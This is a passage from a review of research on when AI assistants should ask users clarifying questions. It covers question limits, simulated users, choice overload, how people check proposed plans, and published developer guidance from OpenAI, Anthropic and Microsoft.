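The last two columns differ because agents can earn many points without asking anything. With no questions, they scored about 35, which is 72 percent of the 49.4 they scored with unlimited questions. The last column counts only the points that questions added. With one question, agents scored 7.1 points less than with unlimited questions, which is a small part of the 49.4 but half of the 14 points that unlimited questions added.

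Total reward and the gain from asking are both useful measures. Total reward shows how well the agent serves all its users, including those whose requests were already clear, but it can make a strict limit on questions look almost harmless when the limit has removed half the benefit of asking. The gain from asking shows that loss. On its own, though, it could make a one-question limit look like a failure, even though that limit keeps half the gain while using about a quarter of the attention.

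Choosing a limit also requires knowing how much each further question adds. In the paper's figures, allowing one question adds about 5.8 points per unit of attention cost, a second adds about 3.3, a third about 1.7, and removing the limit altogether about 1.8. A user who would give up three points to avoid one unit of attention cost should therefore stop the agent after two questions, while one who would give up only one point should let it ask freely. These figures are averages, and they don't measure how many points a real user would give up.

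This study counts a whole message as one question, even if it asks for several things. Under the one-question limit, 64 percent of the agents' messages asked for more than one thing. The three limits still save 68, 47 and 32 percent if you count the separate questions in each message. But the results don't show that agents need only one fact from the user.

Combining questions helped most in online shopping, where a single message could ask about size, colour and price. A limit of one message kept 93 percent of the gain from asking there, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the other three domains. This supports asking about several constraints at once in a short list. But Pu and colleagues found that compound questions were the most common problem with agents' questions in long tasks.

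Limits on the number of questions helped less when the user knew many relevant facts. Zhang and colleagues also tested five of the models on research questions for which the user held between 2 and 20 clues and usually gave one clue per question asked. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the attention required by only 15.6 percent on average and lowered reward by 3.1 points. For a user who would give up three points of reward to avoid one unit of attention, the limits were no better than unrestricted asking.

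### Telling models to ask sparingly

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, instructing the agents to ask sparingly and concisely cut the attention their questions took by only 16 percent and lowered the reward by 2.4 points. The instruction did not make the agents more efficient, because the reward from asking fell about as much as the attention did.

Pu and colleagues got a larger effect by describing the user's situation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with missing information and added a sentence about how busy the user was. The last column shows how much access to the user raised the share of checkpoints the model passed, averaged across tasks.

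| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain from access to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 points |

Describing the user as very busy reduced the number of questions by a third. Some of the lost questions were useful, since the gain fell by 6.6 points. Describing the user as waiting led to 80 more questions than giving no description, but raised the gain by only 2.3 points. An assistant can therefore adjust how many questions it asks based on what it knows about a user's time, although this test covered only one model.

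A strict limit controls the number of questions more reliably, but agents can also take it as a suggestion of how many to ask. In the shopping tasks, agents limited to three questions had a 10 percent higher attention cost than agents with no limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to stating the limit in the prompt. A developer who wants at most three questions may do better to enforce the limit without telling the agent.

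### Choosing better questions

In principle, the assistant should ask only when the value of information exceeds the burden of answering. Dong and colleagues had good results with that rule, but Zhang and colleagues' version didn't reduce the attention that questions took, and it earned two points less than unrestricted asking. In a further test with three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues combined the rule with a strict limit. The agents asked as often as with the limit alone, but the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale. For the same amount of attention, they also earned 4.6 fewer points of reward.

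This is weak evidence against the rule itself. In the adapted version, the model lists up to five interpretations of the request, then asks a question if it expects the answer to make the most likely interpretation sufficiently more probable. This rewards certainty about the request rather than a better result. Also, among the questions that passed the rule, the model's estimates of their value had no correlation with the judge's, and estimates this poor would lead to bad choices under any formula.

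Zhang and colleagues had more success with a method they call memory-guided review. Before the agent sends an optional question, the same model reviews it in a separate step. The reviewer sees the user's earlier replies word for word, a summary of the task so far, and links to the evidence for each point in the summary. It can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the agent already has the answer or can look it up.

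With the same limits, this review cut attention cost by a further 13 percent and lowered the reward by less than one point. It removed 20 percent of the questions with the lowest value scores but only 5 percent of those with the highest. The reviewer needed a lasting record of the conversation. Without one, agents did slightly worse than with the limit alone at equal attention cost. In one follow-up test without that record, 49 of 59 redundant requests were for a phone number the user had already given.

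But review can also block useful questions. The simulated shoppers left an average of 7.1 requirements out of their first message. Even with no limit on questions, agents obtained only 31.1 percent of these. With limits of one to three questions, they obtained 28.3 percent, and adding the review lowered this to 22.6 percent. The reviewer often treated options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. For example, if the page listed the available waist sizes, the reviewer might block a question about which size the shopper wanted. A budgeting assistant could make the same mistake if it found several cheaper flats nearby and concluded that it needn't ask whether the person would move.

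Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the user. This raised the average reward of three GPT models in the shopping tasks from 40.0 to 45.2. But in early tests on retail orders, the rule seemed to lower the reward, so they used it only for shopping.

These results suggest that asking too much is only part of the problem. The same agent can ask for a phone number twice and never ask about size. A limit on questions prevents some of the repetition but doesn't make the agent ask about what it has missed.

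### Some models ask much better than others

Without a limit, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained 7.8 and 7.3 points of reward per unit of attention cost, while the other six models gained at most 3.3. The difference was especially large in telecom support, where GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points from 1.6 questions per task and GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7.

Skill at the task itself doesn't explain why some models gain more per unit of attention than others. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest score when no model could ask questions, but it ranked sixth on this measure. For a user who would give up three points to avoid one unit of attention, the best limit was two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the other five. A fixed rule such as "ask at most one question" would therefore keep the most efficient models from learning much of what they could from a user.

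Pu and colleagues found similar differences among models from late 2025. They made 285 incomplete versions of existing tasks, including office work and code repair, by removing information, and let agents question a simulated user. When GPT-5.2 could question the user, the share of tasks using online tools that it solved at least once in three attempts rose by 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same amount with fewer than half as many questions.

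A language model then examined the attempts in which agents had asked questions. It found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of GPT-5.2's attempts and 8 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. But Gemini 3 Flash more often failed to ask a necessary question, in 31 percent of its attempts compared with 21 percent for GPT-5.2. In code repair, asking often was worthwhile for GPT-5.2. It asked in 81 percent of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent. Sonnet asked in only 11 percent of attempts, and its success rate, which started higher at 79 percent, did not rise.

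### When people welcome questions

The studies above treat questions only as a burden on the user, but people with a health problem often see them differently. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 163 people across four studies discussed their own health questions with AI assistants.

In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two assistants. One answered immediately and then asked for more information. The other had instructions to ask at least four questions before it answered. Eight of the ten preferred to answer questions first. One said it felt like talking to a doctor, and another said it spared them from working out how much information to give. The questions therefore reduced the effort of deciding what to include in the request.

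The second study, with 11 people, was less encouraging. The assistant gave long answers with its questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as things to think about privately. A question placed inside a long answer still gives people more to read, but the assistant may learn nothing from it. Sayres and colleagues then compared different layouts in a third study, with 12 people, and afterward put the questions in the main column and the current best answer beside them.

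They tested this version against Gemini 2.5 Flash with 130 people, who used both assistants in random order without knowing which was which. In the conversations that people shared, the new assistant asked specific clarifying questions in its first reply 88 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Gemini. When people rated each assistant separately, they were more satisfied with the new one's helpfulness, its understanding of their goals, and how efficiently it gave them useful information.

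When people compared the two assistants directly, they again found the new one more helpful and better tailored to their situation. However, they had no clear preference on ease of use or efficiency, and on average they were neutral about which assistant they would choose in future. That last question comes closest to measuring whether the better answers were worth the extra effort.

The two assistants also had different layouts, so the questions may not account for the whole difference. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes with each assistant, which probably made questions less annoying than they would be to someone in a hurry. The study measured people's impressions and did not check whether the advice was better. Still, the participants were discussing their own problems, so their reactions are better evidence about the burden of answering questions than a simulated customer's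 replies.

In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix (2024) tested asking users questions before writing a document for them, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini. Participants requested a short document, such as a letter, and answered three questions about it. They then compared a version based on their answers with one based only on the original request. Across 71 surveys completed by 65 people, participants preferred the version that used their answers in 41, the other version in 25, and neither in 5.

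Sixty percent of participants disagreed that answering the questions was annoying, and 75 percent said the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. Eighty-five percent said they would answer questions if this led to better results, but whether it did was what the study was testing. People left 14 of the 89 sessions before finishing, and those who found the questions tedious may have been among them. Also, only the prompt with the answers included an instruction to add creative insights.

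Participants could then revise both documents by giving further instructions. In the 36 cases where they did, they preferred the version that had started with questions 18 times and the other 13 times. They were almost evenly split, 13 to 12, on which was more useful. These numbers are small, and participants chose whether to revise, but the results fit the argument for proposing a plan first when the user can easily correct it.

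### What simulated users cannot show

Zhang and colleagues and Pu and colleagues both used language models to simulate users. This lets researchers run thousands of conversations, but simulated users don't run short of time or quit because they are tired of questions. Their preferences are also given to them in a written description, whereas a real person may have to work theirs out.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured some of the differences between real and simulated users. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave more details at once. A person might write only that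 they needed help with a return, while a simulated customer would also give a full name, email address and order number. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

Simulated users also tend to give generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on how human-like it was and on willingness to use it again. Asking a simulated user how the conversation went is therefore a problematic way to measure burden. Better instructions do not easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to those people fell.

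*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

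It is hard to say which way errors in simulating users would bias the tests of question limits. If real people give vaguer answers, each question is worth less than the simulations suggest. If they volunteer details that the simulated users withheld, agents need fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of memory-guided review depended on how the simulated users were instructed. With GPT-6-Astra and a limit of one question, the review raised the reward by 11.7 points when users had strict instructions to give details only on request, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmark's original instructions. Limits saved attention with both kinds of user, so that finding is more robust.

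None of these simulations includes people who give up, and that could matter a great deal. In the running example, asking about time gives an expected total of 2.2, counting both the plan and the answer. Suppose a share d of people leave when they see the question, and leaving the $300 gap open costs each of them 10. The total becomes

2.2 + 7.8d.

Asking is then better than proposing evening shifts to everyone (4.4) only if d is below about 28 percent. One short question would probably drive away far fewer people than that, but a form with 20 questions might not.

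### Stakes, reversibility and length

The benefit of a question grows with what is at stake, while the effort of answering stays about the same. This may be why people with unexplained symptoms were so patient. In the 130-person study by Sayres and colleagues, conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the assistant that asked questions and 3.3 with Gemini. Conversations about other health topics were not longer with the questioning assistant. In the earlier interviews, some people preferred the ordinary assistant because they wanted general information, which depended less on their own circumstances.

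Reversibility affects both whether to ask and when. Gulati and colleagues describe this with a simple bound. Let C(t) be the share of the work done by time t that depends on a missing fact. Then

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)),

because the agent cannot undo steps it has already committed to. If 60 percent of the work already depends on a wrong guess, the right answer can provide at most 40 percent of its original benefit.

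How quickly a clarification loses value during a task depends on what is missing. In tasks with online tools, clarifying a missing goal lost value quickly. Agents missing an input, such as which data source to use, could partly make up for it by looking around. They succeeded at least once in three attempts in 46 percent of cases if they learned the input a tenth of the way through the task, 36 percent if they learned it halfway, and 33 percent if they never did.

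Asking early matters more in long tasks, because a wrong guess can spoil more work. In simulated office tasks, agents had wasted almost no work if they received the missing information a tenth of the way through, but up to 22 percent of it if they received the information nine tenths of the way through. Early questions are also easier on the user, who has just made the request and is probably still there. Yet when Gulati and colleagues let models choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, with its first question coming 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

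A conversation about a household plan is short, but the person may live with the result for months. Suppose the burden scores in the running example describe one month of each plan. Asked alone, the question about risk is worth 0.8 over one month, less than the 1 unit it takes to answer, but 4.8 over six months. If the person can drop a bad plan after one month and switch to the best one with no added burden, the question is again worth only 0.8, however long they had meant to continue. An assistant should therefore consider how long someone would be stuck with a mistake. It can suggest cancelling a subscription without asking anything, but it should ask several questions before suggesting a cheaper flat with a twelve-month lease.

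## How people check plans after questions or among options

Assistants sometimes propose plans that break a requirement the user has already stated, as the models in *AdaPlanBench* did. Often only the user can catch such a mistake, and how carefully they check the plan depends partly on how the assistant reached its proposal.

### People accept more plans after questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng and colleagues tested how questions affect the way people check plans. Each of 180 people made three everyday decisions from a pool of six, such as renting a flat, buying a car or installing a smart lock. Every decision had three parts, each with a hard constraint that was stated in the request and a preference that was not. For example, the smart lock had to be working within a week, but the request left open whether the person would rather fit it themselves or pay someone to do it.

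Half of the participants got an answer immediately. The assistant asked the other half about two of the three preferences and then followed their choices. Everyone saw one correct answer and two answers with a planted violation. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan that let them do so but used a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The facts in each answer were accurate and the requirements were on the screen beside it, so participants could find the violation by comparing the answer with the requirements.

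| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted the answer unchanged: all answers | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted the answer unchanged: correct answers | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted the answer unchanged: flawed answers | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Kept the paragraph with the violation | 57% | 66% | No |
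| Named the violation when requesting changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later said they had noticed the violation | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |

All four non-significant differences point towards less checking, so a larger study might confirm some of them. The experiment shows that people accept more answers after questions, but only suggests that they miss more mistakes.

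Participants who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher. Zheng and colleagues suggest the exchange made the particular task feel settled. People may also overestimate how much they check. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI.

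### Less care or a better fit?

The experiment could not separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a more suitable answer. Each person had three preferences, with two options for each. An assistant that asked no questions chose all three at random, so it matched everything the person wanted one time in eight. When it asked questions, it had to guess only one preference and matched everything half the time. Participants who got no questions therefore had more reason to reject an answer because they disliked it. They requested changes to suit their tastes after 19 percent of answers, compared with 11 percent among participants who were asked questions. Someone who turned down a flawed plan because they wanted a different restaurant counted as not accepting it, even if they never noticed the flaw.

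The acceptance rates are consistent with this explanation. Questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of flawed answers by 13, so people distinguished the two about as well as before.

A comparison within the group that answered questions gives better evidence of careless checking. When the violation was in a part the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60 percent of answers unchanged, compared with 43 percent when it was in the other part. Both kinds of answer followed two known preferences and guessed the third, so overall they suited people equally well. People also named the violation less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23 percent, compared with 37 percent elsewhere). People who got no questions named it at almost the same rate as that 37 percent, so people seem to have checked less carefully only in the parts that the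 questions covered. How long people spent reviewing the answer and how many later said they had noticed the violation did not differ significantly.

People may skim a paragraph that gives them what they want, however the assistant got their preferences, so even this result does not show that the questions themselves made people careless. If people do skim for that reason, they would check a plan personalised from stored data just as little. Researchers could test this with an assistant that already has people's preferences and doesn't ask for them.

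The questions in the experiment were also all about preferences. A question about a hard constraint might affect checking differently, because people can probably spot when a plan contradicts something they have just typed. Someone who has just said they can work only two evenings a week would probably notice a plan with four, but they might still overlook that the shifts end after the last bus, even if they had mentioned the bus in their first message.

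### How often people would have to object

In the running example, proposing evening shifts straight away is better than asking about time only if more than about 79 percent of people who are short of time object to the shifts. Participants who got no questions named the violation in only 38 percent of flawed answers. If people objected at that rate, proposing first would have an expected total of 4.4 − 2.8 × 0.38 = 3.3, which is worse than the 2.2 for asking.

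People probably notice a clash with their own evenings more readily than a clash with requirements set by a researcher. They also have more to lose, since nobody in the experiment had to live with the plan. But factual errors are harder to notice. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources. If an assistant understated the rent of a cheaper flat, few people would probably notice before they called the landlord.

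Asking questions can increase the number of flawed plans people accept, even if it makes such plans rarer. If people accept 39 percent of flawed plans without questions and 52 percent after them, the questions must reduce the number of flawed plans by at least a quarter to keep the number accepted from rising (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75). The required reduction is probably smaller, since part of the difference may reflect better fit. A question about a constraint could plausibly achieve such a reduction, while a question about taste might improve the plan in other ways but leave just as many broken constraints.

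### When more options make choosing harder

A set of plans with a low expected minimum cost helps people only if they compare the plans and pick one. The usual worry is choice overload, in which having more options can make people less satisfied or less likely to choose at all. In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery store. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30 percent later bought a jam when the table displayed six, compared with 3 percent when it displayed 24.

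Later studies often failed to find such an effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. A repeat of the jam study with 504 shoppers in Germany also found nothing. However, the results varied more than chance would explain, and some conditions seemed to matter:

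- **Clear preferences.** In one experiment, people chose from either 4 or 16 chocolates. With more chocolates, people who had no ideal chocolate in mind held to their choice less firmly, by 0.72 standard deviations. People who did have one in mind held to it more firmly, by 0.36.
- **Time pressure.** Choosing from 30 chocolates instead of 6 reduced satisfaction by 1.21 standard deviations when people felt rushed, but hardly at all when they didn't. Each of these groups had only 21 people.
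- **Many details.** Choosing from 30 pencils instead of 6 reduced satisfaction when the descriptions covered six features, but not when they covered one.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and found that larger sets of options did have a significant harmful effect once it accounted for four factors. The effect was stronger when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they were trying to save effort. *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt, 2017) found that the effect also depends heavily on what researchers measure, such as satisfaction or regret.

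The two conclusions are compatible if extra options help up to a point and then hurt. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, note that most experiments compare just two set sizes. If satisfaction peaks at 30 options for some people and at 5 for others, going from 6 options to 24 will help the first group and hurt the second. They show mathematically and in simulations that the conflicting results would be likely only if such a peak exists and its position varies. The peak probably comes at a larger number of options when people are familiar with them and at a smaller number when people are under time pressure.

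The running example has a similar peak. Suppose again that one person in ten is both short of time and attached to their home. The best sets of one, two, three and four plans have expected minimum costs of 4.86, 1.98, 1.48 and 1.48, respectively. If reading each extra plan adds 0.3, the totals are 4.86, 2.28, 2.08 and 2.38, so the assistant should offer three plans. If it adds 0.6, because the person is tired or the plans are complicated, the assistant should offer two.

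An assistant's uncertainty about a person also differs from the person's uncertainty about themselves. A parent who knows that evenings are impossible can quickly dismiss half of a long list of plans, so offering several works well even if the assistant knows nothing about the parent. Someone who has never worked nights or moved house can't rule out plans that involve these things as easily, and extra plans could make the decision harder for them without improving their choice.

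### Two plans or four

The "small" sets in Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis contained seven options on average, more than most assistants would offer. *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a field experiment with smaller sets on Alibaba's shopping sites. Over 1.6 million shoppers who had asked about a product without buying it received a follow-up message showing that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Messages with two products led to the most clicks and purchases. Those with three or four did worse, especially for expensive goods. About two thirds of the drop in purchases came from people who never started looking.

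This is strong evidence about unrequested shopping messages, but weaker evidence about plans. Someone who asks how to close a $300 gap has a problem to solve, so they are more likely to read the reply. The shoppers were also choosing among close substitutes, whereas working evening shifts and moving to a cheaper flat suit different people. And a shopper who buys nothing may have made a good decision.

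Even a handful of AI-written descriptions can be too many. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reduced its sets from six items to four after pilot participants felt overwhelmed. Each item initially showed only a title and an explanation, which is probably less text than a household plan would need. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments*, a study of a food delivery platform, found that adding choices attracted new customers but made customers order less often.

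People can also compare plans without checking them. If the assistant overstates the monthly gap, every plan it offers will be designed to close the wrong gap, and comparing them won't reveal the error. A plan that ignores a constraint may even look best. In Zheng and colleagues' materials, a $180 pair of earbuds met the requirement to let in traffic noise, and an $80 pair did not. Participants never saw the two side by side, but a person who did might well have picked the cheaper pair. This is another reason to remove plans that break a stated constraint before offering a set.

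### Which plan comes first

People who don't want to compare every option may take the first one that seems good enough, or keep a default. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe both as common ways to cope with too many choices. The order of the plans and any label such as "recommended" then affect which plan the person carries out.

The order of a long list affects people's choices a good deal. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and language models chose from 48 songs in random order. People favoured early positions far more than most of the models did. This is another reason to distrust simulated users, because a test with them could miss an order effect that real people would show.

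Order may matter less in short lists. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that when the answers to multiple-choice questions were in random order, people picked the first one 20.9 percent of the time, slightly less than the 25 percent expected by chance. People can easily read four short answers before choosing, but four 200-word plans take longer to read, so some people may stop after one.

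In the running example, suppose a share t of people take the first plan without reading the second. If the shifts come first, the expected cost of offering the shifts and the flat is

1.2 + 3.2t.

Even if everyone took the first plan without reading the second, putting the shifts first would give 4.4, the same as proposing the shifts alone. If a fifth of people did this, the result would be 1.84 with the shifts first and 1.92 with the flat first. Getting people to read both plans therefore matters much more than choosing the right order. Before counting the effort of reading, offering both plans is better than asking about time, which gives 2.2, as long as fewer than about 31 percent of people take the first plan without reading the second.

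Labeling one plan "recommended" could affect people's choices more than the order of the plans does, because people may take the label as advice. The label is useful when the assistant has good reason to think one plan is better for this person. When the assistant offers several plans because it doesn't know which is better, the label gives people a reason to stop comparing. Several plans can also create a false impression of agreement. If three out of four involve extra work, people may conclude that extra work is the sensible choice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies a related pressure to conform when people get advice from several AIs at once.

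### What experiments have found to help

Making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce overreliance, which means following the advice when it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance, although people rated the experience less favourably. *First Impressions* (2026) cites another experiment, in which people predicted diabetes with an AI that explained its advice. Guided reflection reduced their overreliance and made their decisions more accurate. Other research found that people spotted flawed claims more often when an AI phrased its explanation as a question.

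People also check more when they benefit from it. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), changing the incentives for people who worked with AI advice significantly reduced overreliance and improved the joint results. An assistant can't pay its users to be careful, but it can tell them the consequences of a mistake, such as being committed to a lease for twelve months.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources in a large preregistered experiment. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on the answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Sources would not have helped much with the planted violations, because the violating paragraphs reported their sources accurately but included a two-week delivery, which broke the one-week deadline.

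Some experiments on choice overload also support simpler presentation. In one, larger sets of options made people less satisfied only when the options weren't grouped into categories. The pencil experiment suggests that a few important details are easier to handle than many. So an assistant could group its plans under "earn more" and "spend less" and begin each with its main drawback. But these experiments measured satisfaction, so they don't show that people would find more mistakes in the plans.

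### What still needs testing

Restating the person's constraints beside the plan may not be enough. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study had the requirements beside the answer and still accepted between 39 and 52 percent of the flawed answers. A separate list may be too easy to ignore. The assistant could instead put each constraint next to the fact that satisfies or breaks it, for instance "needed within 7 days; arrives in 14". Nobody appears to have tested this for household plans.

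Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant show which requirements it has checked and which parts of the plan depend on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people even less careful. They also suggest following the plan with a question that asks people to compare it with a particular requirement, such as "These shifts end at 10 pm. Can you get home?" This requires more thought than "Does this look good?", but it also takes more of their attention, so the assistant should save it for steps where a mistake would have serious consequences.

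For larger sets, *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) makes a mathematical case for presenting options two at a time. Showing options in pairs would suit an assistant that learns from choice queries, which already use small sets. The proofs are computer-checked, but they can't show whether people would examine two long plans more carefully than four.

The assistant could also do more of the checking itself. *VeriPlan* (2025) is a planning tool that translates a user's requirements into formal rules, lets the user adjust how flexible each rule is, and checks a language model's plan against them. Twelve people tried it in the study, too few to estimate how often users would still accept a flawed plan. Such a tool can catch a late delivery or an excessive deposit if it has translated the rule correctly and has the right facts.

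Users rarely ask for such a check. Zheng and colleagues' participants asked the assistant to verify a requirement after only 3 percent of answers. When people later said they had suspected a problem but not identified it, they had still kept the flawed paragraph 90 percent of the time. The assistant should therefore check every stated constraint without waiting for a request and take particular care with the parts it has asked about. The user can then focus on what only they can judge, such as whether they could keep up three evening shifts a week through the winter.

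## What developers tell assistants to do and what assistants do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their views on when an assistant should ask and when it should go ahead. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and was last revised in October 2026. Anthropic's are in a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Both companies leave most of the decision to the model's judgement.

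### OpenAI's rule

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a 2025 OpenAI rule titled "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Under the rule, the model should weigh how likely and how serious a wrong assumption would be against the time and effort a question takes. In a conversation, it should usually attempt the task and state its assumptions. It should ask first if a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear to attempt.

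This is close to the value-of-information rule, which favours asking about time in the running example. OpenAI's preference for attempting the task makes sense if people correct wrong assumptions. A plan that opens with "This assumes your evenings are free" works almost like a question, but only people with busy evenings have to reply. Stating the assumption probably also makes a wrong guess easier to notice than leaving it implicit in the plan.

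OpenAI classed the rule as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that context can override a guideline without anyone saying so. A company that tells its assistant to be quick and direct might therefore unintentionally stop it from asking most questions.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, reports in *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. For example, an agent that pays bills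 automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

The revision also covers requests with several possible meanings. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should cover all of them in its answer if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. An assistant could cover several meanings with a hedged plan or with several plans. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If the model expects the user to regret a choice, such as sending an angry email, it can raise the issue, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision.

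KIberblick reports that, under new guidance on memory, an assistant should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. An inferred preference also cannot override the user's explicit instructions.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and so teaching little about hard cases. The bill example seems to have this problem, because almost everyone would want to know before their money went to an unfamiliar account. People differ widely in whether they would want to be asked a question before getting a budget plan.

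### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic asks Claude to interpret a request in the most plausible way, neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should consider what the person wants right now, the deeper goal behind the request, and any unstated standards they expect the answer to meet. A programmer who asks for help with a bug probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

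The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, though Claude can voice concern about a risky choice. Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. For a household budget, Claude would mention that a variable rate could rise, then help with the refinancing if the person still wants it.

Anthropic tells Claude to look for ways to keep working on long tasks it does alone, because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time. For example, Claude can ask a question and continue in the meantime, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic says the best time to pause is usually just before a destructive action. This agrees with the evidence that a question is more useful when a mistake is hard to undo. However, much of the work may already depend on a wrong guess by the time Claude reaches that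 action.

### Microsoft's design pattern

Microsoft's HAX Toolkit, a collection of design advice for AI products, includes a pattern called "Disambiguate before acting". In this pattern, a system that is unsure what the user wants clarifies it with them first, for example by showing the possible interpretations.

The idea goes back to Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who analysed in 1999 when software should act, ask or do nothing. His answer depended on how confident the software was about the user's goal. In the running example, let p be the probability that the person is short of time, and keep the other two profiles in their original proportions. Including 1 unit for answering a question, the expected costs are:

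- evening shifts: 9p + 1.33(1 − p)
- a cheaper flat: p + 7.33(1 − p)
- asking about time first: p + 1.33(1 − p) + 1

Asking is better than proposing the shifts if 8p is above 1, and better than proposing the flat if 6(1 − p) is above 1. The assistant should therefore propose the shifts if p is below 12.5 percent, propose the flat if p is above about 83 percent, and ask in between. Suppose a long lease makes a mistaken move four times as bad, so that moving leaves people with time for the shifts worse off by 24 instead of 6, compared with taking the shifts. The assistant should then propose the flat only if p is above about 96 percent.

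Microsoft's pattern has the assistant ask before acting, while OpenAI's rule usually has it attempt the task first. The difference matters less for a chat assistant, because its attempt is often only text, and a person can ignore a suggested plan. A program that books a meeting has already acted on its guess.

### How products put questions to users

Some assistants now ask users questions before they begin long tasks. Anthropic's documentation for developers describes a tool that lets Claude stop and ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. The user can also type a different answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude often uses the tool in "plan mode", where it studies the code and proposes a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything.

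OpenAI's deep research feature, which can spend many minutes searching the web and writing a report, launched in 2025 with a similar step. According to OpenAI's developer documentation from that year, a separate model in ChatGPT first asked for missing details and then rewrote the request. The version for outside developers didn't include this step, so companies that wanted to ask their users questions had to build it themselves.

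Gulati and colleagues found that agents that chose when to ask raised their first question about halfway through a task. Asking at the start avoids that delay. Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer, and when each option is a complete approach, the question works as a choice query. The space for another answer lets people reject every option, which PEAR's users could not do.

But these products mostly ask about the finished work, such as which database a program should use or which years a report should cover. The agent does the work, so it has little reason to ask how much effort the user could bear. An assistant that used the same format to plan a budget would need to ask different questions, such as how many evenings a week the user could work.

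### How often models ask

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future by taking action. It measured six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions.

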